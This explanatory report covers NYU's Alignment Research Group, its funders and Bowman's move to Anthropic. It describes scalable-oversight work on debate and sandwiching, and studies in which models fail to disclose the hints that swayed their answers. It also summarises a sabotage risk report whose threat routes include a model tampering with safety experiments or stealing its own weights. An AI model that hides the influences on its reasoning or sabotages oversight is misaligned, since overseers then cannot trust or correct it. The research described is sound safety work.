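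The method makes a model less responsive to hidden influences, but it doesn't make it disclose them. After training, GPT-3.5 never acknowledged a user's suggestion in the responses that the researchers read, even when it had followed one. Chua and colleagues defend the approach by defining faithfulness as consistency, which means an explanation is faithful if it lets a reader predict what the model will do on related questions. By that standard, removing an influence is as good as admitting it, but a supervisor still wouldn't learn about an influence that survived the training.

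A newer paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), also questions the test itself. In its experiments, the prompt includes a hint that attributes an answer to a Stanford professor, and the researchers examine only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account may be incomplete without being false, and a model can also mention a hint that did not influence it. The experiments used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about the test than about the most capable systems.

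*Lie to Me* (2026) covers reasoning models, which produce a long "thinking" text before their final answer. One automated grader rated their reasoning as faithful 69.7 percent of the time and another 82.6 percent, and the two differed by 43 points on hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Both figures are far above the 4 percent for GPT-3.5, though the models, hints and scoring all differ. However, much of the disclosure was in the thinking text and not in the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but none of the answers did. These two figures come from a keyword search and are approximate, but the gap is too large to come from rough counting. A developer who reads the thinking text may now notice an influence that GPT-3.5 would have left out, but a user who sees only the answer would still miss it.

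### Which papers name Open Philanthropy

Three of the group's papers credit Open Philanthropy. Two earlier ones do not.

| Paper | Date | NYU authors | Funders and other supporters credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 2023 | Michael, Mahdi, Rein, Petty, Dirani, Padmakumar, Bowman | Open Philanthropy, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, National Science Foundation, OpenAI |
| Chua and colleagues, biased reasoning | March 2024 | Bowman, Michael, Perez, Turpin | Open Philanthropy, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, National Science Foundation, MATS, Anthropic, FAR AI, NYU, Google Cloud |
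| Arnesen and colleagues, debate training | 2024 | Arnesen, Rein, Michael | Open Philanthropy, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, National Science Foundation, OpenAI, NYU, Constellation |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | April 2022 | Parrish, Perez, Chen, Nangia, Phang, Bowman | Eric and Wendy Schmidt, National Science Foundation, Samsung, Apple |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | October 2022 | Parrish, Nangia, Padmakumar, Phang, Saimbhi, Bowman | None |

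The Schmidts gave on the recommendation of Schmidt Futures, their philanthropic programme. OpenAI, NYU, Google Cloud and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, contributed computing or other in-kind help. The table does not include the 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, the 2024 debate paper by Khan and colleagues, or GPQA, so its credits are not evidence of who paid for those three papers.

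A credit shows that the authors thought Open Philanthropy's money helped, but not how much of the work it paid for. All three credits describe financial support to Bowman rather than to the particular project. Arnesen and colleagues include this credit even though Bowman is not an author and they thank him only for comments. Bowman had several funders at once, and wrote in the launch post on the NYU site that "some of our funding" came from Open Philanthropy.

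The credits also don't identify a grant. The money could have come from the April 2022 award, the BERI grant or the undated Open Philanthropy funding that Bowman announced on the NYU page. The authors do give award numbers for the National Science Foundation's support, so a reader can trace it to particular awards. Two of those numbers appear in all four sets of acknowledgements.

The single-turn paper came out in the month of the award and lists four funders, none of them Open Philanthropy. This is fairly good evidence that other money paid for the experiment. The two-turn paper has no acknowledgements, so it doesn't show who funded the work, which included paying writers about $20 an hour and hiring judges.

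The human debate study has the strongest link to the April 2022 award. Bowman had said that Open Philanthropy's initial funding was for a project inspired by debate. Michael and colleagues began pilot experiments in autumn 2022 and collected debates from February to August 2023. This work overlapped with the year in which Good Ventures Foundation paid NYU. Their paper lists Bowman as responsible for funding.

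The evidence that the grant funded the other two papers is weaker. Arnesen and colleagues continued the debate work, but they cite research from July 2024, more than two years after the award, and the default limit for a project was two years. An extension or another source of money could explain this. Chua and colleagues studied a different subject and had more funders. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Anthropic paid the three authors from outside NYU for part of the project, and FAR AI, a nonprofit, also supported one of them.

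No source connects the BERI grant to a particular publication. Open Philanthropy mentions a dataset in its description of the grant, but doesn't name it or any paper. The dataset could be GPQA or the debate transcripts that Michael and colleagues released for training models. The grant ran for three years from June 2022, long enough to cover both. The arguments from the single-turn experiment are a less likely match, because Parrish and colleagues had collected them before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant.

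## What happened to the group when Bowman went to Anthropic?

The Alignment Research Group (ARG) continued for about two years with Bowman mostly absent, and finished its main debate study and GPQA in that time. Bowman went to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in summer 2022, a few months after Open Philanthropy made its award. He planned the move as a visit but has not returned, and he now dates his leadership of the group to 2022–24.

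### A visit that became a long leave

In the May 2022 notice *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, Bowman told applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor in the coming year than in later years because he would also have a visiting position at Anthropic. He therefore wanted the first few recruits to be fairly independent and to have already done some alignment work.

Bowman announced ARG in a post later in 2022. The NYU paper *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* lists the post as *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.) About a dozen researchers had signed up. Bowman wrote on the NYU site that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments", and that he meant this one to signal a commitment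 to research on the risks of powerful AI. He mentioned that he was on sabbatical at Anthropic.

The group kept recruiting while Bowman was away. He advertised for at least one experienced researcher in the NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, with a start date between March and September 2023 and a salary of at least $90,000. The recruit would lead or oversee projects and set a research agenda with help from junior staff, which would have made the group less dependent on Bowman.

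Bowman's web pages are undated, but they show that his stay at Anthropic grew longer. On an older page, he described a leave from 2022 "through at least 2025", during which he spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. He still advised research at NYU but was not accepting new students. His current page calls the leave "long-term" and says he used to lead ARG. The biography in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU".

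In July 2026, however, NYU named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as ARG's leaders when it announced that Microsoft had selected the group for its External Red Team Alliance, a network of outside researchers in AI safety and security. Membership came with a $25,000 gift. Bowman is the better authority on his own role, and since he is still officially an associate professor at NYU, the university may have reused an old list of leaders. If so, He He and Ren, both assistant professors there, are probably running the group.

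The NYU Alignment Research Group still exists as an affiliation, but its current size and output are unclear. Its front page gives no dated news and refers readers to individual researchers' pages for publications and funding. NYU described the gift as support for "ongoing research" on language models but did not mention a particular project.

### Sandwiching with an Anthropic model

Bowman continued to work on scalable oversight at Anthropic. Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, had proposed the idea of sandwiching in 2021. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) called the proposal "as-yet-untested" and ran a simplified version. None of them listed NYU as an affiliation, though they used the NYU group's QuALITY questions.

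The researchers recruited ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. The other five answered questions about stories from QuALITY, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Participants could talk however they liked to a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as a helpful assistant. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

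| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best method for the model alone had it write out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model picked the most promising attempt. The combined answers gave more weight to more confident participants. No experts took part. The MMLU estimate is the test creators' guess at how a panel of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had unlimited time to read.

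People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, so they must have been using its knowledge while rejecting some of its mistakes. One MMLU question concerned a deed that limited building on a piece of land to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres. The participant asked what such a restriction was called, and the model answered with a term that was not among the four options. The participant cleared the conversation, asked for definitions of three of the options, and then asked which of them fitted the restriction. The model chose "negative covenant". The participant cleared the conversation again, asked the model the whole question, and got the same answer, which was correct.

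Other participants asked a separate true-or-false question about each option to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and checked whether these appeared in the story.

The help also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while accuracy rose only from 57 to 75. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them. The QuALITY group, who could check claims against the story, went from underconfident to about the right level of confidence.

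The gains may look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded one person from each group of five. These two had scored 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY without help, so they hardly counted as non-experts, but excluding them made it harder to see cases where the model added nothing. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor could not do. This probably taught them little about later questions, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted work. However, it let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

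More importantly, unlike in debate, nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, so its errors were accidental. The experiment showed that researchers could study sandwiching with the models of 2022. It gave much weaker evidence that conversation alone would be enough to supervise a deceptive system, and Bowman and colleagues did not claim this.

### A shared plan for debate

In 2023, Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, drafted a debate research agenda for Anthropic and NYU. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, they proposed training AI debaters to win while the judge practised on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

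In some versions of the original proposal, a debate branches into smaller disputes until the judge has to settle only one point. Bowman and Lanham wanted a single free-form conversation that the judge would assess as a whole. They expected this to be less brittle, but some questions would take enormous effort to resolve and others might be impossible. The judge could also leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case, so when debate failed, it might end in a draw, an outcome Bowman had asked about in 2022.

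In a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described how NYU and Anthropic had divided the work. The NYU group had created QuALITY and GPQA and run the debates between people. At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan led experiments in which versions of Claude 2 served as both debaters and judge.

In Radhakrishnan's experiments, each debater wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The judge could not see the story and was told to trust only the quotations that software had matched to it. A debater's reward increased with the judge's preference for its answer. The researchers trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested it on 500 others.

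The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67 percent, so the first had not merely become better at guessing. The debaters improved by about 100 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess, so a trained debater would beat an untrained one about 64 percent of the time. However, stronger debaters did not clearly make judges more accurate. The 4.6-point gain was measured across successive versions of the judge, with debaters of varying strength, so it is better evidence that training judges improves accuracy than that training debaters does.

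In the slides for the December talk, Bowman thanked Open Philanthropy and BERI, among others, for funding "the NYU efforts". He did not list them as funders of the Anthropic experiments, or say which funder supported which project. Still, this acknowledgment is the closest public link between the BERI grant and the group's debate research.

### Where the researchers went

According to his MATS profile, Bowman leads an Anthropic research group on AI alignment and welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation. Welfare here means the possible interests of AI systems themselves. He worked on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists under October 2025. The roughly 60-page report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe resulting from sabotage by the model was very low.

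Bowman (2025) said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had hoped to make three independent arguments: that the model was incapable of serious sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough, because the model could already do considerable harm if unmonitored, the team could not rule out rare lapses in its behaviour, and Anthropic lacked some of the infrastructure needed to catch them.

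The team instead examined nine routes to disaster, such as a model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For each, it set out the evidence that the risk was low. The work took about six months and involved asking hundreds of people about who would notice a problem and how fast they would respond. METR, an independent nonprofit, reviewed an unredacted version and agreed with the conclusion while disputing some details. This is still research on overseeing AI, but it concerns a company's safeguards for a product already in use, whereas the NYU research had students judge debates about short stories.

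Julian Michael, who led the human debate study, also left for industry. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025) lists him as head of the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, in April 2025. Michael writes on his own page that he now works on AI safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta, and he still lists debate among his main interests. Ethan Perez, a co-author of the first debate experiment, was at Anthropic by February 2023, when Bowman described him in Potts (2023), *Podcast episode*, as an NYU alumnus. Shi Feng, whom Bowman and He He jointly supervised as a postdoc until 2024, became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

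### Did the move cost NYU its project?

Arguably, NYU lost the project's leader almost as soon as it received the award. The payment that was probably for Bowman's work came in the year to June 2023, and he was on leave for most or all of that year. He also decided to take no new students, so nobody would replace those who finished.

On the other reading, the move gave the research access to stronger models while people at NYU kept it going. The research did continue at NYU. Michael and colleagues collected all their human debates during Bowman's leave, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael published the 2024 study of debate training without him as an author. It is less clear that the NYU work benefited from stronger models. The human debates mainly needed people's time, the Claude 2 experiments took place at Anthropic, and the NYU researchers trained their own debater using a small model that anyone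 could download.

The second reading better fits the period up to 2024, roughly when a two-year project from April 2022 would have ended. After that, the first seems closer to the truth, at least for debate, since both Bowman and Michael had moved on. It is not clear whether Open Philanthropy knew about Bowman's visit to Anthropic when it chose the project, though he announced the visit publicly a month after the award.

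Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have some documented connections. Cotra gave feedback on the 2022 sandwiching paper, and Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, announced that he was moving to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Both came after the April 2022 award, and neither is evidence that a connection with Anthropic influenced it.
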